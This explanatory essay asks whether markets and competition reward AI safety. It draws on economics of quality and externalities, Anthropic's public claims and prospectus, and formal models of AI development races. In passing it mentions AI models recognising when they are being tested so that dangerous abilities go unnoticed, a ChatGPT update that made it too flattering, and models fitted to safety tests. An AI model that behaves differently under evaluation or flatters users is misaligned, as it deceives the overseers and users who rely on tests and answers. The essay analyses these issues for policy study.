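# Can AI companies win by being safer? Markets, metrics and the incentive to build safe systems

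## What it means for a market to select for safety

Companies that develop artificial intelligence compete for customers, skilled staff, investment and permission to operate. People who study AI disagree about whether this competition makes AI systems safer. Some expect buyers to favour safer systems, so that careful developers grow and the rest copy them. Others expect the pressure to release products quickly to reduce safety, and a third group thinks the outcome depends on what buyers and developers choose to measure. The dispute matters most for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Much of the reasoning comes from older economic work on how markets select among firms, who bears the cost of accidents, and what happens to quality that buyers cannot see.

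### How markets select

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, proposed that economists treat the economy as a mechanism that selects survivors, so that they need not assume managers foresee the future or even know how to maximize profit. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, open with his test, under which firms that realize profits survive and those that lose money disappear, whatever reasoning led to the result.

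Selection works partly through growth and partly through copying. If customers stay with one developer because its coding assistant deletes fewer of their files, that developer can hire more people and train larger models, and its rivals will study what it did. Deleting fewer files would then be a competitively selected property, meaning a feature that spreads through the industry because it makes a firm more likely to win customers, staff, capital or market access. This can happen without anyone intending it. A founder's sincere worry about accidents does not spread unless it changes what somebody will buy, fund or permit.

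Customers can select for safety, and so can regulators, engineers and investors. A regulator can keep a product off the market. An engineer can turn down a job offer or resign. An investor can fund a loss-making company for years or refuse to. These groups also have different information. A customer knows how the product performs on her own work, while an employee may know about internal test results that no customer will ever read.

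Developers also have to differ in safety, or buyers who care about it have no safer option to choose. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models on two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). Across 24 months of releases, accuracy rose clearly but reliability barely changed, and the leading providers had similar reliability. Two benchmarks are limited evidence, and newer models may differ more, but a customer comparing those 15 would have had little reason to switch supplier for better reliability.

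### What "safety" covers

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, define a safe AI system as one that is unlikely to cause harm, whether through malicious misuse or through malfunction. This is the broad sense, and the one to keep in mind. Rabanser and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for a limit on how bad the consequences are when an agent fails. (An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as editing files or placing orders.)

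Some more specific properties contribute to safety, and a developer could in principle sell any of them.

A system is robust if it behaves safely across a wide range of circumstances, including when someone is trying to make it misbehave. In an example from Rabanser and colleagues, a customer-service agent lacks robustness if it handles "cancel my subscription" but mishandles "end my plan".

Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand a system's inner workings, including why it produced a particular output. If a bank uses an interpretable system to decide on loans, a loan officer can find out whether it rejected an applicant because of her income or her postcode. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers often cannot trace a given output of today's models to its causes.

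Verified reliability is a failure rate measured on stated tasks and checked by someone other than the developer. Suppose an outside laboratory tests an invoice-reading tool on 10,000 invoices whose totals it already knows, and publishes the result that the tool misread 50. That number is more useful to a buyer than the developer's own assurance that the tool is highly accurate. Knowing which 50 it misread would help her even more because, as Rabanser and colleagues point out, accuracy alone doesn't show whether a tool fails predictably on certain tasks or at random. If the tool always fails on handwritten invoices, she can send those to a clerk.

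### Who gains when a failure does not happen

A market responds to who gets hurt as well as to how often a system fails. Private harm is loss to the system's buyer or user, while third-party harm, which economists call an externality, is loss to people outside the sale.

Suppose a firm runs 10,000 tasks on a model that fails 1% of the time, and a safer model would fail 0.5% of the time. Switching to the safer model would cut the expected number of failures from 100 to 50. Each failure costs the firm $200 and outsiders $300.

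| Who bears the loss | Loss per failure | Loss avoided over 50 failures |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer | $200 | $10,000 |
| Outsiders | $300 | $15,000 |
| Everyone together | $500 | $25,000 |

Suppose a safety improvement is worth $25,000, with $10,000 of the benefit going to the buyer and $15,000 to outsiders. A buyer who counts only her own costs will pay up to $10,000 extra for it, so the market rewards safety at 40% of its value. If the developer can deliver the improvement for $8,000, the sale goes through and outsiders get $15,000 of protection free. If the improvement costs $18,000, the sale fails, even though it would have left society $7,000 better off.

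The developer can earn at most $10,000, and the buyer will bargain to keep some of it. If they split it evenly, the developer will spend at most $5,000. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), an analysis of safety incentives in AI supply chains, models this kind of bargaining along with competition among the firms that buy from a model provider. Delay also costs money. Bengio and colleagues note that a firm that holds a model back for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious rivals. Formal models of AI races describe this situation.

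The $200 and $300 are invented, and a great deal depends on the ratio between them. When nearly all the loss falls on the buyer, as when a coding assistant breaks the buyer's own software, the buyer benefits directly from reliability and competition has a fair chance of supplying it. Competition is less likely to protect outsiders. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a system that generates sexual images of real people without their consent. The victims suffer the harm, while the user who asked for the image gets what he wanted and might well pay extra for a system without a safeguard against this, so customers like him select against safety.

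Preventing catastrophe raises a further difficulty because average failure rates are a poor measure of it. Most AI agent failures are benign, but a few are catastrophic, according to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026). Rabanser and colleagues score safety by multiplying the probability that an agent breaks a constraint by the expected severity when it does. They leave this score out of their overall reliability average because averaging would understate the danger of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1%.

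Suppose each task in the example also carries a one-in-a-billion chance of an accident that costs the world $5 billion. Over 10,000 tasks the expected loss is $50,000, twice the benefit in the table. Yet about 99,999 buyers in every 100,000 would finish their 10,000 tasks without such an accident, so hardly anyone could learn from experience which developer had halved the risk. If an accident did happen, the buyer would also bear only a small part of the loss.

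*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) treats catastrophic AI risk as a market failure on grounds like these. It cites a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts said that safety research deserved more or much more priority. When the question's examples included everyday accidents such as biased decisions, the combined share stayed about the same, but fewer respondents chose "much more". An opinion survey cannot establish that companies underinvest in safety, but the shift hints that these experts saw the largest shortfall in work on severe risks.

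### When the buyer cannot see the quality

So far the buyer has known that one model fails 1% of the time and the other 0.5%. If she didn't, she would have no reason to pay even the $10,000.

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) works through the consequences using used cars ("lemon" is American slang for a bad one). Sellers know how good their cars are and buyers do not, so good and bad cars must sell at the same price. In the model, with dollar amounts added here for convenience, owners value their cars at amounts spread evenly from $0 to $2,000, and buyers value any given car at 50% more than its owner does, so every car should change hands. But at a price of $2,000, the average car on offer is worth $1,000 to its owner and $1,500 to a buyer, so nobody will buy. At $1,500, the owners of the best cars withdraw, the average value to owners drops to $750, and a buyer would pay only $1,125.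 Whatever the price, the average car on sale is worth only three-quarters of it to a buyer, so no cars sell.

Real markets seldom collapse so completely, and Akerlof said he chose cars because they were easy to understand, not because they were realistic. But his remark that the return on good quality goes mainly to the group when buyers judge by a group average also applies to AI. If a developer halves its failure rate without publicizing it, buyers think slightly better of AI models in general, and its rivals get most of the benefit.

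Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, tested the idea on 330 people. Each participant made 30 decisions about skin-cancer images, loan applications and hotel reviews that might be fake, and could either answer alone or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time, and bad ones, or "lemons", 15%. Without information about quality, people delegated too little when three of the ten systems were lemons and too much when nine were.

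Showing participants an accuracy score helped them enough to offset a doubling in the number of lemons. The score was only partly informative, because a third of the lemons also scored well. When six in ten systems were lemons, a high score raised the chance that a system was good from 40% to 67%. When nine in ten were lemons, it raised the chance from 10% to 25%, and the benefit of disclosure faded. Even participants who could identify the good systems with certainty delegated only about 58% of their decisions to them. Erlei and colleagues fixed the price and simulated the sellers, so their experiment provides evidence about how buyers behave but cannot show whether good sellers would leave.

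It also made quality easier to judge than much of the AI market does, since participants found out after every decision whether the answer had been right. Economists sort goods by when buyers can judge them. Buyers can inspect clothes before paying, but they have to drink wine to judge it. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added the credence good, a product whose quality buyers cannot judge even after using it. Organic food is a standard example, since buyers cannot taste how it was grown. (Some economists use the term a little differently, for services such as car repair, where the customer can tell that the car now runs but not whether it needed the new part.) Everyday reliability in an AI system is more like wine, since buyers can judge it through use. Protection against rare disasters is a credence good, because a year without an accident looks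 the same whether the system was safe or lucky.

Akerlof listed institutions that counter the problem, including guarantees, brand names and licences. A guarantee moves the risk to the seller. If the developer in the example refunds $200 for every failure, it saves $10,000 by cutting failures from 100 to 50, and the buyer doesn't have to believe its claims. The outsiders still bear their $300 loss unless the law makes someone else pay for it.

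Reputation depends on buyers being able to notice that something went wrong and stop buying. Laboratory evidence fits this. In *The Economics of Credence Goods*, Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) had 936 people trade in sixteen versions of a market where sellers knew what buyers needed and buyers did not. Letting buyers recognise sellers they had dealt with before made little difference to efficiency. Reputation did help in earlier experiments they review, where buyers could judge quality after purchase. In the 2011 experiment, competition lowered prices and increased trade, but sellers still often supplied inadequate quality. The remedy that mattered was a liability rule requiring sellers to supply quality good enough for the buyer's problem.

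That is strong support for guarantees, but the laboratory rule removed the option of selling too little, and no court works that well. Bengio and colleagues consider it unclear whether existing liability law suits AI, because victims may struggle to trace a harm to a particular design choice, and developers, application builders and users share the responsibility.

Inspection lets buyers rely on an expert's judgement instead of their own, which helps if the inspector is competent and honest. But sellers with the most to hide gain the most from certification, and a lax inspector will certify them. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of TRUSTe, which certified the privacy practices of websites. A 2009 study by Edelman found that the certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones.

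### Proxy metrics and Goodhart's law

Inspectors and buyers usually rely on a proxy metric, a measurable stand-in for a quality that is harder to measure, such as a benchmark score for reliability or a thumbs-up for good advice. According to Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. If a call centre pays its staff for short calls, some calls will be short because employees hang up on difficult customers. Bengio and colleagues use the term goal misspecification for a similar problem in AI development, where the objective that developers specify is an imperfect proxy for what they want. Training a model on user approval can go wrong in this way. Safety scores have the same problem, because a developer can raise one either by making the model safer or by fitting the model to the test. A buyer who sees only the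 score will pay the same in both cases.

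## The view that markets will reward safety

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the best-known supporter of the view that markets will reward safety. Its leaders speak of a race to the top, in which one developer's success with safer products pushes its rivals to make theirs safer too. Former OpenAI employees founded the company, partly because they thought OpenAI put too much emphasis on products and too little on safety. Anthropic's leaders may well believe in the race to the top, but the argument favours the products they sell, so their statements also serve as advertising.

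### From one careful developer to a whole industry

The argument starts from the claim, set out in Dubach's *Two Anthropics* (2026), that a developer that cares about safety has to compete at the frontier, because otherwise developers that care less will set it. Rivals could ignore even excellent safety practices published by a laboratory with a mediocre model. Anthropic's share prospectus goes further. *Safer AI through more powerful models?*, in The Business Times, highlights the company's premise that making AI safer requires making it more powerful, although more powerful systems are also more likely to act in unexpected ways.

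The developer then has to show that it doesn't lose business by being safe. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a conference in Washington that the company works hard on safety, security and reliability and doesn't see this "as being in conflict with having the best model", CIO Dive reported. In an interview for *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* (Kahn, 2025), he said there were "synergies" between safety research and what companies want to buy, because "businesses value trust and reliability". According to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), which paraphrases the same interview, Amodei thinks that enterprises want models that are easily controlled and understood, and that such models are also necessary to avoid disaster.

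Buyers pay mainly to avoid their own losses, so this view depends heavily on whether the safety work they pay for also reduces risks to everyone else. If the research that makes a model follow a bank's instructions also stops a much more powerful model from escaping control, the bank is paying for both. How far the two overlap is an open question. A bank benefits from a model that invents fewer figures, but gains little from a filter that blocks questions about dangerous viruses.

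Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, said in WIRED's *Teaching AI to Think Responsibly* (2025) that no business had ever told her "we'd really like a less safe product", just as nobody asks a carmaker for worse crash tests. She said businesses build their daily work around Claude and, once they know it makes up fewer facts and produces less harmful content, have no reason to switch to a competitor that scores lower. She compared the result to a minimum safety standard set by the market itself.

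Her point about requests is weaker than it sounds. Although hardly anyone asks for a less safe car, many people ask for a cheaper or faster one. Similarly, AI customers ask for lower prices, quicker answers and fewer refusals, and a developer may have to give up some safety to provide them. She also said that customers often choose Claude because the models are good, with safety as the other reason.

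Recruits can also push AI companies to be safer. Daniela Amodei says most people join Anthropic for its mission, and she thinks outsiders underestimate how much employees care about not hurting anyone. Few people can do this research, so a rival that keeps losing them has a reason to copy Anthropic's practices even if it loses no customers.

Regulators can then require every company to follow practices that one company adopted on its own. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* proposes light disclosure rules that would make industry best practices public and help set a baseline for how responsible labs train their models. Lawmakers have already done something similar. According to The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, they built laws around the companies' voluntary frameworks. These laws gave the frameworks legal weight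 but let the companies decide what to put in them and check their own compliance.

David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, saw the same step as a scheme. Kahn reports that Sacks accused Anthropic of exaggerating the dangers to win support for rules it was best placed to meet. Even if Sacks is right that Anthropic would benefit, the rules could still prevent accidents.

### Failures that customers notice

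The argument is most convincing for failures that directly harm the customer. If a coding assistant deletes a company's database, the engineers find out quickly, know which assistant did it, and can try a different one the same day. Kate Jensen, who runs Anthropic's business in the Americas, told Kahn that customers ask whether the model did what they told it to do. She said that following instructions shouldn't set one supplier apart from another, but for now it does.

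Large customers can switch suppliers, and some already use several. According to Kahn, the design-software company Figma runs one product on Claude and others on models from OpenAI and Google, while Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, moved part of its office software to Claude after finding that it handled spreadsheets better. Both companies chose based on performance, which Kahn considers the main reason for Claude's growth.

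Public complaints can get a company to act even faster than lost contracts can. In April 2025, users objected that an update had made ChatGPT too flattering, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on a Sunday that some fixes would arrive the same day.

A supplier has less incentive to prevent a failure if customers are less likely to notice it or trace it to the model. Suppose each customer pays $100,000 a year, and one in twenty will leave after a failure that they blame on the model. If customers notice 90% of one kind of failure and blame the model for 80% of those they notice, each failure costs the supplier an average of $3,600 in annual sales (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.05 × $100,000). If they discover only 5% of the security holes in code that the model wrote, and trace 10% of those to the model, each hole costs the supplier an average of $25. A supplier that looked only at sales would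 spend up to $3,600 to prevent the visible failure and up to $25 to prevent the hidden one, even if the hidden one could do the customer far more damage. These figures are invented, but any realistic ones would show a gap in the same direction.

Safety incidents can cost a company money even if it loses no customers. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes a passage of Anthropic's prospectus in which the company warned that such incidents might force it to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense".

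Lightspeed's *AI safety vs AI scalability is a false dichotomy* argues that companies in regulated industries will want AI systems whose workings people can inspect, because they can't tell a regulator who asks about a decision that "the model said so". Lightspeed is an investor in Anthropic and stands to gain if this is right. The argument fits what a Salesforce manager told Kahn, that customers in finance and health care had pushed Salesforce towards Anthropic because they thought its model more secure. But both industries are heavily regulated, so part of this demand probably comes from regulators and only reaches developers through the market.

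Dario Amodei also limits the argument, telling Kahn that selling to businesses gives Anthropic better incentives than selling to consumers. Consumer companies, he said, tend to end up selling advertising, which gives them a reason to make their products addictive. But what pleases consumers also affects Anthropic's sales to businesses. Anthropic's prospectus, as quoted by The New Republic, calls individual consumers a "powerful top-of-funnel engine", because people who like Claude at home press their employers to buy it.

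### What Anthropic told investors

A company that sells shares to the public must issue a prospectus describing its business and risks, and investors can sue if it misleads them. In a draft prospectus that Wang and Soni of Reuters reviewed in September 2026, Anthropic wrote that it believed building reliable, trustworthy and secure AI systems was "a collective responsibility and that the market will reward it". Anthropic did not back this prediction with a figure for what safety had earned so far.

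In the same draft, according to Wang and Soni, Anthropic said the returns on its safety investments were unclear. It called the work "resource-intensive" and said it had to divide limited funds between computing power, expensive staff and safety. It didn't disclose what it spent on safety research, though earlier that month it had said that safety took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July.

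Anthropic was much more definite that new models increase revenue by driving customer usage. It also said that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases was part of staying at the frontier. An investor could conclude that releasing models makes money but remain unsure whether safety does.

Companies have good legal reasons to list every risk they can think of, so the caveat about returns doesn't prove that Anthropic privately doubts the race to the top. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, says in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly disclose a long list of risks. But two of the warnings in the version that Anthropic filed publicly on October 26 bear directly on the argument. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company said a failure to manage safety risks could damage its brand and its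 results, which would be a market penalty for poor safety. The company also said that the rest of the industry might not adopt similar safety measures, a risk that would be small if the race to the top worked reliably.

Investors seem to have taken the penalty seriously. Trevor Noren, an analyst at Sage Road Research, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) that the more immediate question was what "model misbehavior" meant for the company's ability to grow. Investors still bought the shares, and Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). But Anthropic's revenue had grown twelvefold in 2025, and the share price doesn't show how much of that money, if any, investors were paying for safety.

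### Why safety frameworks spread

The main evidence that rivals copy safety practices comes from safety frameworks. In these documents, developers set out which dangerous capabilities they will test for and which safeguards they will add if a model has them. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, Google DeepMind published a framework in May 2024, and Meta published one in February 2025. In a document from its Transparency Hub, Anthropic describes its policy as "a model for industry-wide safety standards".

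The other developers may have imitated Anthropic, as that order of events suggests, but Dubach points out that similar frameworks don't prove it, since pressure from regulators could have pushed every developer the same way. Anthropic's document lists some of that pressure next to its policy, including a G7 code of conduct and the commitments developers made at a summit in Seoul.

A deadline explains the timing of Meta's safety framework better than Anthropic's example does. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, Meta and other companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. Meta published its framework that month, a few days before the summit opened.

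OpenAI is a better case for imitation, because it published only three months after Anthropic and well before Seoul. But the British government had already asked leading developers to publish their safety policies ahead of its own summit in November 2023. OpenAI also probably did not fear losing many customers, because Anthropic was a small competitor, with fewer than 200 employees in late 2023 by Kahn's count. If OpenAI did copy Anthropic, concern for its reputation, its staff or future regulation seems a more plausible motive than lost sales.

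Both explanations can be true. Governments may have learned from Anthropic's policy what to ask for, then asked every company for it. In that case, the race to the top would deserve some credit, but customers would have had little to do with it.

One possible test of whether markets reward safety is whether developers keep their frameworks strong when governments lose interest. In an interview for WIRED, Steven Levy asked Daniela Amodei whether the Trump administration's reduced emphasis on safety had jeopardized the strategy. She thought it was "still quite effective", because of customers and employees. The test is imperfect, however, because a California law that Anthropic endorsed requires developers to disclose what they are doing to prevent catastrophes.

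### The developer that doesn't follow

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, accepts that competition brings some improvements. When a model is untrustworthy, customers get upset and its maker hurries to fix it, and once one company has a fix, its rivals need one too. But he argues that this pressure to be safer doesn't ensure that no developer acts unsafely. Every relevant developer has to adopt practices that are safe enough, which he calls the adoption problem. Meta, for example, took 17 months to follow Anthropic just in publishing a safety framework.

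A single developer that lags on safety can account for much of the risk that remains after others improve. If five developers each run an independent 2% risk of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 9.6%. If competition leads four of them to cut their risk to 0.5%, the chance falls to about 3.9%. That large improvement is a good reason to want a race to the top, but about half of the remaining risk now comes from the fifth developer. Even if the other four became perfectly safe, the chance would still be 2%.

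Adler concludes that a race to the top also needs rules, which would raise the standard of the least careful developers. He adds that, as far as he knows, Anthropic has never claimed the race would be enough by itself.

At a safety summit in San Francisco in November 2024, Dario Amodei called for mandatory testing and said that nothing verified whether companies were following their own safety plans. Public attention and employees' concern had created some pressure, he said, "but I do ultimately think it won't be enough" (Bloomberg, 2024). He didn't mention customers, so one could still argue that they will succeed where the public and employees fall short, though he doesn't seem to be relying on that. A year later he told *60 Minutes* that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies making decisions about AI and wanted heavier regulation (Rogelberg, 2025).

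He has also become more frank about the difficulties safety work creates. In February 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Anthropic was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and that its safety work made things even harder (Fortune, 2026). This is hard to reconcile with his claim that safety and having the best model don't conflict, unless safety work makes things harder at first and customers reward it later. Even then, a company has to survive until the reward comes, and its rivals may press ahead in the meantime. When Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*).

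## The view that competition wears safety down

Jared Kaplan's reason for dropping Anthropic's pledge is the central claim of the opposing view. On this view, a careful developer loses ground to its rivals until it cuts the same corners, instead of raising their standards. Bengio and colleagues describe the same pressure when they warn that a firm can lose market share by doing extra testing. This pressure adds to the problem of third-party harm.

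Economists and philosophers have put this argument into formal models. They specify the players, their choices and their payoffs, then look for a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. These models are useful because building one requires stating every assumption, and the results depend heavily on a few of them. They can't establish how real companies behave.

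### Cutting safety to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), published in the journal *AI & Society* in 2016, sets out the best-known model. In the model, several teams race to build an AI so powerful that only the first one matters. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its safety level is the chance of avoiding disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the payoff is somewhere in between, and is lower when there is more enmity between the teams.

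Suppose team A has a capability of 2.0 and team B 1.9, and each considers a rival's victory worthless. If both choose a safety level of 0.9, A wins by 1.1 to 1.0 and B gets nothing. B would do better to cut its safety to 0.75, which would give it a score of 1.15 and a 75% chance of the full payoff. A would then have to cut its own safety to about 0.84 to stay ahead, and B could overtake again at 0.7. The teams actually choose only once, but following these replies leads to the equilibrium, where B has no safety left to give up and A barely beats it with a safety level of 0.1. The more capable team still wins, but the chance of disaster has risen from 10% to 90%.

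Less enmity between the teams lets the winner keep more safety. If each team values a rival's safe victory half as much as its own, A can keep a safety level of 0.2. B could overtake by cutting its safety to 0.1, but its payoff would then be 0.1, the same as if it let A win (half of 0.2). When the teams know each other's capabilities, the winner's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

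*Racing to the precipice* finds that adding teams can also increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. In the paper's example, one reason is that the best two of many teams are likely to be close in skill, so the leader can do little for safety without losing its lead.

More surprisingly, information about the teams' capabilities makes the race more dangerous. Suppose each of two teams is equally likely to have any capability between 0 and 2, and neither knows its own or its rival's. Both then choose full safety, because cutting safety by 0.1 would reduce a team's payoff from winning by a tenth and raise its chance of winning only from 50% to about 55%. If both capabilities become public before the teams choose, the chance of avoiding disaster falls to 58% on average, because many teams now know they are in a close race.

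In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of arriving first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe. In the model, a larger share of the industry's resources goes to speed when the same total is divided among more firms. A likely reason is that a firm's safety work matters only if that firm wins, and it is less likely to win when it has many rivals.

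Once the number of firms passes a critical point, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda says they do this "because other firms are racing." Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the winner if it goes well, a catastrophe costs every firm 150, and the two outcomes are equally likely. Winning is then worth −25 on average, while losing to a rival is worth −75, because the loser gets no prize and still faces the risk of catastrophe. Every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, but if someone is going to, each would rather be the one to do it.

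Giving each firm more resources lowers the risk of catastrophe when AGI arrives if there are fewer firms than the critical number, but raises it if there are more. In the first case, firms use enough of the extra resources for safety to reduce the risk. Limits on computing power could therefore make catastrophe more likely in an industry with few firms.

The model is also relevant to David Sacks's charge that Anthropic supports regulation for its own benefit. According to the University of Chicago, Bueno de Mesquita thinks firms may want common rules because they relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. This motive is self-interested, but a firm can have it without exaggerating the danger or hoping that the rules hurt its rivals.

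### When danger makes rivals slow down

Firms in a real race can watch each other and change course. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that choose at every moment how fast to advance their capability, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). Safety, which includes research and the preparedness of institutions, improves at a fixed speed between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the leading firm's capability stays within what the current level of safety can handle. Once the leader goes beyond that point, a disaster can strike at any time and end both firms' profits for good. Until a disaster happens, a firm's profits grow with its own capability and shrink with its rival's.

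Suppose a year of progress at racing speed raises a firm's own profits by 40% and cuts its rival's by 20%, and safety improves half as fast. If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety, each makes an extra half-year of progress every year, and their profits grow about 10 percentage points faster, half the difference between 40 and 20. Both firms therefore do better when both keep pace with safety if racing carries a disaster risk above 10% a year.

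A firm whose rival will race no matter what has less reason to slow down. If a firm with a small lead slows, it gives up half of its 40% and gets nothing back from its rival. Racing forever therefore remains an equilibrium until the risk reaches 20% a year. Between 10% and 20%, the firms could end up either racing or pacing. At a risk of 15% and a discount rate of 25% a year, pacing is worth 6.7 times a firm's current annual profit and racing only 5 times, but neither firm can get there by slowing down on its own.

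In general, the thresholds depend on the rate α at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, the rate β at which a rival's progress lowers them, and the speed g at which safety improves, as a fraction of racing speed. The two thresholds are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, so faster safety research lowers both. If safety improved at 90% of racing speed in the example, the thresholds would fall to 2% and 4%, because the firms would gain little by racing. Patience can also lead firms to prefer pacing, since patient firms give more weight to the greater danger later in a race.

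Fudenberg and Koh then let firms hide their progress until they deploy a model, so a firm can build up a lead before its rival finds out and responds. With the numbers above and a constant risk of 15% a year, their formula implies that pacing can continue despite a delay of up to about four years between building a model and revealing it, but at 11% the limit falls to about eight months. They suggest that developers could shorten the delay by letting an outside evaluator track their internal work.

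This is the most hopeful of the race models, because the profit motive alone can lead firms to slow down. But it assumes that both firms know the risk and agree on it. If the risk is 30% a year but the firms believe it is 5%, they will race. The model also has only two firms, and neither can speed up safety research or sell a safer product.

### Releasing before the tests are finished

Developers also have to decide when to release a finished system. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models this decision as a game between two firms, each with a system that may be unsafe. Each firm can release its system in the first period, or test it and release it in the second. Early release reveals whether the system is safe, and the firm can withdraw it if it isn't. The firm pays for part of any harm and society bears the rest. A firm that releases before its rival gets a larger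 share of the later market, partly because user data improves its product and customers face switching costs.

Suppose the firms' systems are so similar that either both are safe or both are unsafe. The probability that both are safe is 70%, and testing always reveals whether they are. Early release earns a firm $10 million if its system is safe and costs it $30 million in liability if not, an average loss of $2 million. In the second period, firms with safe systems earn $10 million each if they released at the same time. If only one released early, it earns $16 million and the other earns $4 million. The table shows a firm's expected total.

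| | Rival waits | Rival releases early |
|---|---|---|
| Firm waits | $7.0 million | $2.8 million |
| Firm releases early | $9.2 million | $5.0 million |

Each firm expects to earn more by releasing early, whatever its rival does. Both therefore release untested systems and expect $5 million each, although they could have had $7 million each if both had waited. The incentive to release early is stronger when the firms use similar technology, because an early lead is most valuable when the rival's system is also safe.

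Competition can also make firms too slow. If tests are unreliable and the systems are similar, each firm may wait for the other to release first and reveal whether the technology works. Choi and colleagues find that as the technology becomes more likely to be unsafe, firms go from releasing too early to releasing too little, and then to holding back as they would if they cooperated. In some cases a firm rushes only because it expects its rival to rush, which they call a race driven by fear of missing out.

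They also work out how much liability a single firm should face. If consumers gain $3 for every $1 of profit, the firm receives a quarter of the benefit, so its incentives match society's when it pays for a quarter of the harm. Making it pay for all the harm would delay release too long. Competition can cause firms to release too early even when liability is set correctly, so they also see a case for direct regulation.

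Their assumption that firms can withdraw an unsafe system is reasonable for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but if the harm is irreversible, releasing a system is a poor way to find out whether it is safe. Testing before release may also be less informative than their model requires. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models have become more likely to recognise when they are being tested, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed.

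### How much of the race comes from the prize

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates the reasons for racing. In the paper's model, each of several labs chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all of them have at stake. Labs that finish sooner have better odds of winning a commercial prize and also get their money sooner.

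Gan calculates how much an extra month of delay must reduce cumulative hazard, roughly the sum of the monthly risks of catastrophe, before a lab will accept the delay. Three labs acting as one would accept it for a reduction of 0.25 percentage points, which covers the cost of waiting for their money. A lab acting alone requires three times as much, 0.75 points, because it bears only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds. It requires another 7.5 points because delay lowers its odds of winning the prize. The total of 8.25 points is 33 times what the labs would require together.

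This hurdle is Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much arriving early improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs have at stake.

In Gan's main scenario, racing labs take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised the labs' joint payoff would extend this to 69 months and cut the chance to 6%. Removing only the prize for speed would cut it to 12%, closing 91% of the gap. But if the labs first had to count all the hazard they add, removing the prize would close only 39% of the gap. The prize and the labs' disregard for some of that hazard multiply each other's effects, so neither has a single correct share of the gap.

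These figures depend on assumptions and do not measure the AI industry. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose κ so that racing labs would put half their computing power into capability research. Averaged over both orders of removal, the prize accounts for 65% of the gap in the main scenario, but 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%.

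Labs respond to better safety research by going faster, which cancels part of its benefit. If safety research produced knowledge 25% faster and labs kept their original speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. Because labs would speed up, it would fall only to 66%.

Gan is also less hopeful than Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues about one developer slowing down alone. In their model, competitors slow down too if the firm's commitment is credible, and everyone can end up better off. In Gan's main scenario, rivals slow down only partly, and if the prize is small compared with the labs' other stakes, they may speed up. He therefore expects little from voluntary pledges about speed unless they bind every lab. According to Bengio and colleagues, most risk management was still voluntary in early 2026.

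In Gan's model, publishing every research finding immediately would remove both motives, because no lab could get ahead and each would bear the full hazard of its own research. He notes that in practice publication takes time, labs would keep some work private, and foreign rivals could also use the findings.

### Competition among the firms that buy AI

None of these models allows a developer to win customers by making its product safer. The labs in Gan's model, for example, serve customers, but the revenue doesn't enter their payoffs. The models therefore can't be used to test the claim that the market rewards safety.

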